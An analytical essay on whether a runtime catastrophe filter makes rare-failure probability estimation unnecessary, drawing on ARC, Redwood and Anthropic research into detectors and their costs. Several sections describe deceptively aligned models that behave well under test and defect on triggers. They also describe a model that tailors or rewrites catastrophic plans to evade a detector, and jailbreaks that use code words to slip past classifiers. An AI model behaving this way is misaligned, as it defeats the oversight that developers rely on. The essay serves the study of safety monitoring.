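# Does a reliable catastrophe detector make it unnecessary to estimate the probability of rare AI failures?

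## The estimate, the detector and the two ways to use it

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine learning model will produce a kind of output that is too rare to turn up in tests. Much of the work on language models comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit for theoretical AI safety research. ARC is concerned with catastrophes, outcomes so bad that they must not happen even once. A model that causes a catastrophe once in every ten million runs will probably pass testing, and then people will run it far more than ten million times.

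ARC's approach assumes a catastrophe detector, a procedure that checks whether acting on a model's output would be catastrophic. This assumption is slightly odd, since anyone with such a detector could presumably run it on every output and block the catastrophic ones. Whether that makes the estimate pointless depends on what ARC is estimating and what kind of detector it has in mind.

### The engineering assistant

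The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, published in 2024. M is a powerful AI engineering assistant. It takes a project description x and suggests an action, M(x). People want its help with engineering, and they want it never to suggest, on some strange project description, a step that ends in a doomsday device. The detector C takes the suggested action and returns 1 if it would lead to large-scale harm and 0 if it wouldn't. The input distribution D is a specified random source of project descriptions. The quantity of interest is

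P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

In words, it is the probability that M, given a project description drawn from D, suggests something that C flags. A rare-failure estimate approximates this probability without requiring any observed failures.

The probability is undefined until someone chooses the input distribution D. D could approximate what real users will type, or it could represent a red team, the people whose job is to find inputs that make a model misbehave. ARC suggests thinking of a red team as a random process that produces inputs. Even if the team finds nothing in a month of trying, its process may still have a small chance of success, and that chance is a reasonable thing to estimate.

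C has to be a formally defined function, but it can still cover behaviour such as "M writes buggy code". *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) shows how to formalise this example by giving M's output to GPT-4, asking it to think step by step about whether the code has bugs, and checking whether the answer ends in YES. The paper's own experiments use a far simpler C, which returns 1 when the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), from Johns Hopkins University, uses the same set-up, so researchers outside the Alignment Research Center now work on the formal problem too. Single tokens are not the real worry, since a filter could easily block them, as the Center's blog version of the 2024 paper, *Low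 Probability Estimation in Language Models*, points out.

### Estimating what no test turns up

The obvious way to estimate the probability is to draw inputs from D, run M and then C on each, and count the outputs that C flags. With 10,000 runs, if C flags one output in a hundred, the count will be near 100 and the estimate will be good. If C flags one in 100,000, the count will be zero about nine times out of ten, and if it flags one in a trillion, the count will almost always be zero. So seeing no flags in 10,000 runs barely helps distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from one in a trillion.

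The two models pose very different risks when released. Suppose M will produce N = 1 billion outputs in deployment, from inputs that resemble D. The one-in-100,000 model will trigger C around 10,000 times, while the one-in-a-trillion model has about one chance in a thousand of triggering it even once.

Wu and Hilton point out that when a probability is well below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always 0, so it can't be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. More samples lower this threshold but don't remove it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, imagines a budget of a billion runs and asks about events rarer than one in a billion. He cares about such small probabilities mainly because of distribution shift. The inputs a model receives after release can differ from the ones in D, sometimes because an attacker chose them, and a failure that was extremely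 rare on D can become much more common.

Importance sampling draws more inputs from where failures are common, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose that project descriptions involving a virology lab make up one in 10,000 of D, that C flags M's answer to one in a hundred of them, and that C flags nothing else. The true probability is then one in a million, and 10,000 ordinary samples would most likely contain no failures. If we instead draw 10,000 samples from a distribution in which half of the descriptions involve a virology lab, about 50 outputs should be flagged. Each of those inputs was 5,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under D, so each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Together they add up to a hundredth of a failure in 10,000 runs, which is one in a million. The estimate is unbiased if the weights are correct, but the method needs to find inputs that trigger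 C, and if it finds none, the estimate is zero.

Activation extrapolation doesn't require any observed failures. The researcher runs M on ordinary inputs, records its activations (the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output), fits a probability distribution to them, and uses the tail to estimate the chance of the rare event. In the single-token case, C returns 1 if the target token gets the highest score, so the researcher records how far the target's score falls below the best rival's on each run. If this shortfall follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the target wins only when the shortfall drops five standard deviations below its average, which happens roughly three times in ten million. A more elaborate version splits each recorded activation into two parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be paired with any second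 part, so ten thousand real runs yield 100 million synthetic ones. In both versions, the samples establish only the middle of the distribution, and the estimate of the tail depends on the assumption of a bell curve or of independence.

### Models that behave well under test

Some rare failures happen because a model receives a strange input by chance. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model has harmful aims but behaves well while it classifies its situation as training or testing. In Hilton's simplified example, the model checks on every input, unknown to its developers, whether the year is 2032 yet. It does exactly what they want if the answer is no, and something completely different if the answer is yes. Testers could give it newspapers with altered dates, but an intelligent model would probably detect the inconsistencies and identify the input as a test.

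Such a model should still occasionally mistake a test for the real thing and act on the mistake. If it does this once in ten million inputs, a round of 10,000 tests has one chance in a thousand of catching it. ARC adds that the model might not even need to tell the two situations apart. Models spend much more time in deployment than in training, so a model that attempts a catastrophe at some small constant rate could easily make no attempt during training and still make one eventually.

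ARC hopes that a rare-failure estimate would expose this model, and the estimate wouldn't have to be very accurate. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model is very unlikely to take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model sometimes takes one on purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that the deceptive model's rate is 10⁻⁷ and the benign model's is 10⁻³⁰. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred would still tell them apart.

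This seems right as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on D, because there is nothing to estimate unless the slip has some probability under D. Hilton proposes randomising the details that testers can't get right. For example, they don't know who will be president in 2032, so they draw the name at random. The hope is that some combination of details in the distribution would convince the model. ARC accepts that this won't catch every case. A deceptive model might misbehave only on one specific input that the red team hasn't thought of or can't construct, and the estimate could then be low even though the model is unsafe.

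### What the detector has to be like

ARC requires C to have a reasonable chance of catching everything M outputs that people would consider a catastrophe. There must also be some useful M that almost never triggers C. ARC says it doesn't currently know how to build such a detector.

It helps to put the detector's errors into symbols:

- p, the failure probability, is the probability that one output of the model is in fact catastrophic, whatever C makes of it.
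- r, the recall, is the share of the model's catastrophic outputs that C flags.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless outputs that C flags.

With all three taken over inputs from D, the target quantity splits into true alarms and false ones:

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = rp + f(1 − p).

Strictly, the estimate is of the probability that the detector raises an alarm, which can differ from p. If a deceptive model has p = 10⁻⁷ and the detector catches one catastrophe in a hundred with no false alarms, that probability is 10⁻⁹. This is a hundred times lower than p, but still far above the value for a benign model. If the detector instead has perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, the probability is about 10⁻⁵ for both models, and the comparison is useless. Telling these models apart is therefore possible with poor recall, but it requires false alarms to be rarer than the failures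 the estimate is meant to find, which is a very demanding requirement.

That is why the definition of catastrophe is so demanding. Wu and Hilton say that, to avoid false positives, a catastrophe would have to be something the model couldn't trigger by accident. ARC's example is the destruction of all life on Earth. ARC classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic.

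The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does have a default picture of how to attempt the construction, in which a weaker AI system that people trust examines each action that M suggests. To make up for being weaker, the trusted system gets more time to think than M had, and it can question M about the purpose of each part of the action and look for inconsistencies in the answers. It can also run experiments to check M's claims and look for side effects, and it can flag anything it doesn't understand as a precaution. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 restatement of the programme, describes a similar detector, a deliberative system built out of several copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigates whether the model is up to something. Detectors that reason at length, question the model or use tools before giving a verdict are deliberative detectors.

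M may be much smarter than its examiner, which could lower the detector's recall. Recall depends on the model as well as the detector, because r is the share of this model's catastrophic outputs that C flags. If M can work out which catastrophic actions the examiner cannot recognise, and limits its catastrophic actions to those, both r and the estimate fall to zero. Flagging doubtful actions helps, but it also raises f, and the arithmetic above leaves very little room for that. ARC plans to look inside M to distinguish an action that looks benign because it is benign from one that looks benign because M chose it to look that way, but this research is unfinished.

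The detector is still an assumption, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't made it a priority. In 2024 ARC thought the search for estimation methods was more likely to fail than the search for a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account from 2026, still has the probability of catastrophic failure as a target. It also lists a function for scoring outputs, "even a slow and impractical one", among the things the programme needs, and its author considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

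### An oracle that can't be consulted in time

Paul Christiano described this set-up in 2016, before he founded ARC, as a model of learning with catastrophes. An agent acts in a series of episodes, and each episode produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, an oracle, such as a quality analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, including an invented one. The agent can't consult the oracle while it is acting, because a person wouldn't have time to review each proposed action. A single catastrophic transcript in the real world counts as failure.

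Christiano also assumed that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. ARC similarly requires a useful M that almost never triggers C. With unlimited access to the oracle, one could in principle search every possible environment for a catastrophe, train the agent against any that turned up, and repeat until none did. Estimating the probability of rare failures is an attempt to avoid this search, which grows exponentially.

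For powerful systems, Christiano originally wanted the judge to be a team of humans and AIs more competent than the agent it was judging. ARC now assumes by default that the judge is weaker than the agent but has more time. Such a judge is easier to imagine building, but also easier to fool.

ARC's reason for keeping the detector out of deployment has changed too. In the 2016 model, the obstacle was time. In 2024, ARC assumed that filtering every output would be too expensive, and in 2025 it said that C might take much longer to run than M.

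### A calculation or a gate

The same C can be used in two ways. In the first, C is part of a calculation made before deployment and is never applied to live outputs. The researcher combines M and C into a single function that takes an input and returns 0 or 1, then estimates how often it returns 1 on D by running it a limited number of times or analysing its internals. Developers can use this single estimate to choose between models or decide whether to release one.

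In the second job, C is a runtime filter that checks each output before it takes effect and can block it. A filter doesn't need D and doesn't produce an estimate of p. But it has to run N times, so in the example above a budget of 10,000 runs becomes a billion. The relevant r and f are those on the inputs people actually send.

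## The objection that a filter would do the job, and how reliable it must be

ARC takes a catastrophe detector for granted, and the objection asks why nobody would simply switch it on. If C can tell a catastrophic output from a harmless one, a developer can put it between the model and the world and stop whatever it flags. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. C is reliable. It flags almost all of M's catastrophic outputs, and it doesn't flag so many harmless ones that M becomes useless.
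2. The developer can afford to run C on every output.
3. C reaches its verdict before the output takes effect.
4. Whenever C flags an output, the system has a safe fallback action, something harmless that it can do instead.
5. So the developer can use C as a runtime filter, and the only catastrophes left are the few that C misses.
6. A rare-failure estimate made with the same C doesn't stop any catastrophes by itself.
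7. So a developer who has such a detector and wants to prevent catastrophes should build the filter, and doesn't need the estimate.

If the premises, steps 1 to 4, all hold, the rest seems to follow. Suppose the engineering assistant will produce a billion outputs, of which one in ten million is catastrophic. A developer with a perfect estimate knows to expect about 100 catastrophes. That is useful to know, but all 100 will still happen unless the developer acts, for example by retraining or shelving the assistant. A developer with the filter doesn't know the number but doesn't need to, because when the assistant suggests the same 100 steps, C flags them and the users get a refusal or a referral to a human engineer.

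The filter also provides a kind of estimate, because its log records how often C raises an alarm. The log comes too late to help decide whether to release the model, but it covers the inputs people actually send, whereas a rare-failure estimate applies only to D.

This difference matters most for a model that fails only when a trigger appears. *Where did D go?* compares such a model to a trojan, a piece of software whose author knows something about the deployment environment that the defender doesn't. For example, the deployed system's sensors might report four significant figures while the test platform's report three. The essay objects that recent mathematical results from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) don't cover this kind of asymmetry, because they fix the input distribution D before the estimator runs. ARC gives another example, a model that acts catastrophically when its input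 contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Testers who can't factor the number can't write that input, and an ordinary D gives it a negligible probability, so the estimate for this model could be tiny. A filter that meets the premises would still work, even if nobody foresaw the trigger, because it examines the output after the trigger has arrived.

The argument looks sound to anyone who accepts its premises, as long as the goal is to prevent catastrophes. But its seven steps don't rule out other uses for the estimate, such as deciding whether to release the model.

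### The case ARC concedes

All four premises clearly hold for one kind of output, a single token, which is also the kind that researchers have studied. If one particular token were catastrophic, the developer could compare each token with the forbidden one before printing it. This check would make no mistakes, because "catastrophic" here just means producing that token. It would take almost no time compared with running the model, and the model's second choice would be an obvious fallback.

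The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this objection by listing the single-token setting among the limitations of its experiments, because a filter would be easy to build. The target tokens in those experiments had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, so each would appear between once and 10,000 times in a billion outputs, on average. With a filter, they would never appear. The estimation methods had a budget of about 65,000 runs of the model to approximate these probabilities, which the filter would make irrelevant.

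ARC answers that the behaviours it worries about involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world, as when a model forms a plan and carries it out. The objection's premises are weaker for these behaviours. Nobody can write down a list of forbidden plans. The same instruction, say to open a valve, may be routine in one project and fatal in another, and ARC notes that C might need the input x as well as the output to distinguish the two. A plan with 500 steps may contain no single step that a filter could recognise as the catastrophe. Asking GPT-4 whether a program has bugs is an intermediate case. It is a usable filter, but it makes mistakes and requires running a second model after the first.

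The concession is therefore fairly narrow. It shows that filtering beats estimation on the toy version of the problem, which ARC chose because it is easy to study. But it also shows that the definition of the estimation problem doesn't exclude a filter. The formula P(C(M(x)) = 1) applies whether or not anyone could run C on every output. Whether a filter would do the job depends on facts about C that aren't in the formula, starting with how often C is right.

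### How many catastrophes get through

"Reliable" is vague, and for a filter it is easy to make precise. M produces N outputs, a fraction p of them are catastrophic, and the filter flags a fraction r of those. The expected number of catastrophes that get through is

N · p · (1 − r).

The table below again takes N as one billion and p as one in ten million. The last column assumes that catastrophes get through the filter independently of one another.

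| Recall r | Expected uncaught catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 100 | practically certain |
| 0.9 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

A recall of 99%, which would be excellent for most purposes, here leaves a better than even chance of an outcome that must not happen even once. To reduce that chance to one in a hundred, the detector must miss no more than one catastrophe in 10,000.

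The recall a filter needs also depends on p, which the objection says the developer doesn't need to estimate. Suppose the developer tests M on 10,000 inputs and sees no failures. By the usual statistical rule, this result is compatible at the 95% level with a p as high as about three in 10,000. At that rate, a billion outputs would include 300,000 attempted catastrophes, and the filter could miss only one in 30 million of them if the expected number of uncaught ones is to stay at 0.01. If p is really one in a trillion, the expected number is 0.001 with no filter at all. So without some idea of p, the developer can't say whether a recall of 0.99 or 0.9999 is good enough.

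The objector can correctly reply that a perfect detector is good enough whatever p is. But this makes the first premise much stronger than it sounded, because C must then be close to perfect. If it isn't, the filter's developer needs some of the information that the estimate was meant to provide.

### Recall on a test set and recall on the model

The r in the formula is recall on this model's own outputs. Developers can't measure that directly before the catastrophes happen, so they would have to measure recall on a collection of examples, and the two figures can differ greatly.

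*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built for a deliberately harmless task. A language model continued three-sentence excerpts from stories, and the researchers treated any continuation in which a character was injured as a catastrophe. They assumed that people could examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions in deployment, so they trained a small classifier on human labellers' judgements to act as the filter. The system discarded any continuation the classifier rejected and tried another.

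On a test set of ordinary snippets, the filter missed two of the 2,447 that were injurious, a recall of about 99.92%. It also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This didn't matter much, because the story model could always write another continuation, and people who compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones liked them about equally.

The classifier missed two injuries in a test set of about 100,000 snippets. At the same rate, it would miss around 20,000 in a billion snippets. Showing that a filter is much better than this takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that recall is at least 0.9999, a tester needs about 30,000 positive examples and no misses. Injuries made up 2.4% of the test snippets, so Ziegler and colleagues would have had to label about 1.2 million snippets to find that many. They raise a similar problem, since their best classifier missed two injuries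 on the whole test set and their worst missed three. For outcomes like a doomsday device, there are no 30,000 real examples to use, so testers would have to invent them.

Recall was much worse on snippets that people had written to get past the filter. The team hired contractors to write these snippets and gave them a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements. With the tool, a contractor needed 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the original classifier accepted. The team then trained the classifier on earlier successful attacks, and the time rose to 26 minutes. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. Test-set recall did not reflect this improvement, because the original and later classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries.

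However, many of the successful attacks were borderline. In a sample of ten against the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died. The classifier was also small by today's standards, at 304 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do substantially better, but they expected the situation to stay qualitatively the same because larger models still fail to understand many things that people understand.

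The contractors are a rough stand-in for a model that picks its outputs with the detector in mind. Suppose C has a recall of 0.99 on the test set, and consider three versions of the engineering assistant, each of which would produce a billion outputs:

- One pays no attention to C. It attempts 100 catastrophes, C catches 99, and one gets through.
- Another can tell which of its plans C would recognise, and drops them. It attempts only the one that C can't see. C catches nothing, so r is 0, and again one gets through.
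- The last can tell which plans C would recognise, and rewrites them until C no longer does. It attempts 100, r is 0 again, and all 100 get through.

The test-set recall is 0.99 in every case. In the middle case, the filter's recall on this model is zero, but it still achieves a lot because it deters 99 catastrophes. In the last case it achieves nothing. A developer who sees few or no alarms can't tell these two cases apart, or tell either from a benign assistant. The premise that C is reliable therefore has to mean that it is reliable against M, even if M is trying to get past it. Test-set recall supports that premise only if M's catastrophic outputs resemble the test examples.

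### A detector too weak to filter with

The most interesting reply from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is that an estimate can work with a detector that is far too unreliable to use as a filter. Poor recall lowers the estimate, but as noted earlier, a deceptive model can still stand out from a benign one. In the online discussion of ARC's 2024 post on tail risk, a reply from ARC's side suggested that at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough.

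That sounds extremely lax. Suppose a deceptive assistant produces a catastrophic output once in 10,000 times, and C flags one in a million of those catastrophes. A billion outputs would include about 100,000 catastrophes, and a filter built from C would stop 0.1 of them on average. Testing wouldn't help either, because 10,000 test runs would probably include a catastrophe or two, but C would almost certainly fail to flag them.

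Yet the model triggers C with probability

r · p = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰,

while a benign model, whose true failure probability is practically zero, triggers C only by false alarm, with probability f. If f is far below 10⁻¹⁰, the two models differ by a large factor, and a good enough estimate would reveal it. No one could find this difference by ordinary sampling, since the first alarm would take around ten billion runs. But estimating probabilities too small to sample is exactly what ARC's methods are for.

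Elsewhere in the post, ARC takes the same idea further with the example of an AI guarding a diamond in a vault, and a thief who tampers with the sensors so that the diamond still seems to be there. No tampering detector will be perfect, but even a skilled thief might be caught one time in a trillion. ARC hopes that this would be enough to estimate and then minimise the probability of detectable tampering.

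A weaker detector does need a lower false-alarm rate, however. The deceptive model stands out only if f is smaller than rp. With p at 10⁻⁴, f must be below 10⁻¹⁰ if recall is one in a million, and below 10⁻¹⁶ if recall is one in a trillion. These are bare minimums that assume perfect estimates. If f is exactly 10⁻¹⁰ in the worked case, the deceptive model's probability is only twice the benign one's. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true probabilities would have to differ by a factor of more than 10,000 to guarantee that the estimates rank the models correctly, and f would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁴.

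### False alarms that a filter can live with

A filter can tolerate a false alarm rate, f, that would ruin the estimate. If f is one in a thousand, a filter on a billion outputs blocks about a million harmless ones. This is a nuisance for the users who requested them, but they can ask again or take the fallback, and users of the other 999 million outputs won't notice. Redwood's filter was still usable with an f of about one in four.

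Here are two detectors side by side, with a deceptive model whose p is 10⁻⁴ and a benign one whose p is practically zero:

| | r = 0.9999, f = 10⁻³ | r = 10⁻⁶, f = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes let through in a billion outputs | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Harmless outputs blocked | about 1 million | almost certainly none |
| Alarm probability, deceptive model | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Alarm probability, benign model | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² |

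The detector on the left stops all but ten of 100,000 catastrophes. It is of little use as the C in an estimate, because the two models' alarm probabilities differ by only a tenth. A few million ordinary runs could measure a gap that small, but we couldn't tell from the gap alone whether it came from real catastrophes or from a slightly higher false-alarm rate. For a model with a p of one in ten million, the gap would be one part in 10,000. The detector on the right stops no catastrophes, but its alarm probabilities for the two models differ by a factor of a hundred.

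A developer could build either kind of detector from the same measurements, by requiring all of them to be too large or just one. ARC sketches a detector that flags an action only if 20 measurements of it are all too large. If each measurement is too large in one harmless action in a hundred, independently of the others, all 20 are too large with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. If each has an even chance of being too large in a catastrophic action, again independently, the detector flags about one catastrophe in a million, which is the recall in ARC's remark. A filter could instead flag any action for which at least one of the 20 measurements was too large. It would miss only about one catastrophe in a million, but would block about 18% of harmless actions.

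That example depends mostly on the independence assumption. If M had information about the measurements, it could keep all 20 low together, and then neither version would catch anything. Harmless actions could also set off several measurements for a shared reason, which would push the false-alarm rate far above 10⁻⁴⁰. ARC has a similar concern, that the examining system might misclassify some harmless actions as catastrophic, just as image classifiers are easily fooled by specially altered pictures.

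False alarms are also easier to identify with a filter, because it flags a specific output that an engineer can inspect and judge harmless. Activation extrapolation returns only a number such as 10⁻¹⁰, and the developers can't tell from it whether they are seeing rare catastrophes or rare mistakes by C. They can't check by sampling that f is below 10⁻¹⁰ either, because that would take tens of billions of harmless outputs. They would need a rare-failure estimate for a similar model that they already knew to be benign, and it isn't obvious where they would get one.

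### What the reply leaves standing

The objection requires a more reliable detector than ARC assumes. ARC asks only for a C with a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and a C could meet that standard without being worth installing as a filter. A critic who says "you have assumed a detector, so use it as a filter" is wrong about such a C because it isn't reliable enough, even if running it takes no time or resources.

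But the reply doesn't answer the objection as stated. The objection is that if C has a recall of 0.9999 on M's own outputs, and the other three premises hold, then filtering prevents the harm and the estimate is unnecessary for that purpose. This would be true even if an estimate could also use a much worse detector. To answer the objection, ARC has to deny that the detector would need little compute, run quickly and have a safe fallback, or else find a use for the estimate other than prevention.

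The reply also sets a stricter requirement than it seems to, because ARC's "one in a million" is the chance of catching any particular catastrophe, not an average. Suppose a detector recognises 99 kinds of catastrophe perfectly and always misses the hundredth. If M's catastrophes were spread evenly over the kinds, the detector's recall would be 0.99, almost a million times ARC's figure. But a model that can exploit the gap will produce the hundredth kind. This detector is therefore worse for ARC's purposes than one that catches every kind one time in a million, though it would be far better as a filter for a model that isn't choosing its outputs strategically.

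Both uses of C fail against catastrophes that C cannot detect. The filter lets through all N · p of them, 100 in the standard example. The estimate returns only C's false-alarm rate, the same as for a benign model. ARC accepts this. Better mathematics wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the false-alarm rate more accurate.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to close the gap by looking inside M, a plan it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. In the version ARC outlined in 2025, the developers first make C robust enough that M can fool it only by deliberately thinking about how to do so. They then use the internal workings of M and C to explain why C normally returns 0. A second detector, A, returns 1 whenever C returns 0 for an unusual reason, and the developers estimate the probability that either C or A returns 1. ARC says that most of the details are missing.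 If the plan worked, though, A would cover the same blind spots for a filter, as long as the developer could run it on live outputs, and the objector would have a better detector for the first premise.

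## The cost and delay of checking every output

The objection's second premise is that the developer can afford to run C on every output. In a 2024 post on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumes the opposite, that C is cheap enough to use while training M but "prohibitively expensive" as a filter on everything M produces afterwards. ARC gave no figures. Since then, several AI companies have put filters on their products and published some of the costs, most of which are low.

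### What companies pay for filters

Most of these filters target misuse, such as attempts to get help with weapons or hacking. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but prompts called jailbreaks can get around this training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built from two language models. One reads the user's prompt and the other reads the main model's answer as it is written. The filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests on jailbreaks held out of training, the main model refused over 95% of attempts with the filter, compared with 14% without it.

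Anthropic invited 405 people to break an earlier prototype, and in more than 3,000 hours none of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the good cost figures and the good human test results come from different systems.

That gap has since closed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt the older filter and compared it with three successors. The first reads the answer together with the prompt, because attackers had learned to make the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. This made the filter harder to beat but took 50% more compute. The second is a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The third replaces the small classifier with a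 probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the main model computes anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

| Filter | Added compute (older filter = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
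| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the last system would add roughly 1% to compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on that system. The vulnerability rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the order of the bottom three rows could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt version of the older filter. The fall in added compute is much larger and doesn't depend on a few events.

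Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report similar savings at Google DeepMind. They say monitoring a model with another of comparable ability could double the cost, whereas their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model used as a classifier. They also built a cascade that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, only when the probe's result is uncertain. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

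These probes classify prompts rather than outputs, and detect only requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study missed 9% of short attack prompts, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that another model had embedded in a story. Flash did better on the last two, missing 14% and 21%. A filter for catastrophes might need a recall of 0.9999, and neither the probe nor Flash is close to that.

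OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy, is probably the closest thing to a deliberative detector in a commercial product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In areas such as biology, small and fast classifiers first select the content that the Safety Reasoner reviews, so that figure already reflects at least some of the compute that a cascade saves.

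So "prohibitively expensive" is wrong for the detectors companies now use. But ARC had deliberative detectors in mind, and one of those could easily use a hundred times as much compute to examine a plan as M used to write it.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade might make even that affordable. Call the cost of producing one output with M 1. If the first stage costs c₁ per output, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of outputs to the second, the average cost of filtering one output is

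c₁ + e · c₂.

Suppose the first stage is a probe with c₁ = 0.001 and it escalates one output in a hundred. If the second stage costs as much as M, the filter adds 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.011, or about 1%, to the cost of running M. If the second stage is a deliberative detector that costs 100 times as much as M, the filter adds 0.001 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.001, which roughly doubles the total cost.

The formula fits Anthropic's results well. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first stage used about a third as much compute per check as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Its share of the filter's compute should have been 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, which is the figure Cunningham and colleagues give. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that used almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic should have reduced the filter's compute by a factor of 0.43/0.055, or about eight, which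 they also report.

An escalation rate of 5.5% is acceptable when the second stage is a small language model. If the second stage were a deliberative detector that used 100 times as much compute as generating an output, the same rate would raise total compute to 6.5 times the original. To keep the increase to 1%, the probe could escalate only about one output in 11,000.

A more serious problem is that catastrophes the first stage misses never reach the second. If the probe flags 99% of M's catastrophic outputs, the cascade's recall can't exceed 0.99, however good the deliberative detector is. In the standard example, at least one catastrophe gets through on average. The developer can lower the probe's threshold to miss fewer catastrophes, but the probe then escalates more harmless outputs too. If reaching a recall of 0.9999 meant escalating 10% of outputs instead of 1%, the deliberative detector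 would cost ten times as much as running M.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that a cascade sometimes scored slightly better than its compute-intensive second stage alone, apparently because the two stages made different mistakes and the first screened out many false alarms. They caution that this advantage might not hold against a real attacker, who only has to get the weaker stage to classify a prompt as safe.

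Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. This seems plausible when the attacker is a user typing prompts. It is less reassuring about a deceptively aligned model, because that model produces the activations itself, and the tests with human attackers don't measure how well a probe would work against it.

### Paying per output or per version

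ARC's alternative to the filter isn't free either. The filter's cost grows with every output, while the developer pays for the estimate once for each version of the model (and again for each new input distribution). Suppose a filter costs k times as much as running M, where k is c₁ + e · c₂ for a cascade. Over N outputs it costs kN, so if the estimate costs E, the filter is cheaper when

k < E/N.

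The Alignment Research Center's 2025 plan gives some idea of how large E might be. One algorithm would build a mathematical explanation of M during training, and a second would use that explanation to produce the estimate. ARC says that if building the explanation took as much computation as training M, this would be "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The second algorithm is allowed as much time as it would take to run M and C together on n samples, which is n(1 + k) units. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, that is about a million units, compared with 100 billion for running the same C on a billion outputs. E is therefore roughly the computation needed to train M, because the second algorithm adds little.

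The break-even k is therefore the ratio of training compute to lifetime inference compute, the compute spent on running the model. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much compute as running the model on one. Training on 20 trillion tokens would then take about as much compute as running the model on 60 trillion. Angell, Singhal and colleagues write in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that models may be queried billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day and 1,000 tokens per query, inference compute would equal training compute after 60 days and be about six times as large after a year.

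| Filter on this model for one year | k | Cost (training = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade starting with a probe | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 0.237 | 1.4 |
| A second model as costly as M | 1 | 6 |
| Deliberative detector on every output | 100 | 600 |

An estimate at the price ARC would accept costs 1 on this scale, much more than the cheapest filter and much less than the deliberative one. The estimate and a filter cost the same when k is about 0.16. The exact figures depend on my illustrative traffic, but regardless of those figures, heavy use favours the estimate, while light use or replacing the model after a few weeks favours the filter.

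ARC's willingness to pay also weakens its claim about cost. A developer willing to double its training costs to avoid a catastrophe shouldn't call a filter prohibitive for costing 1.4 times as much as training. To be prohibitive, the filter would have to cost many times more than that, as the deliberative detector does.

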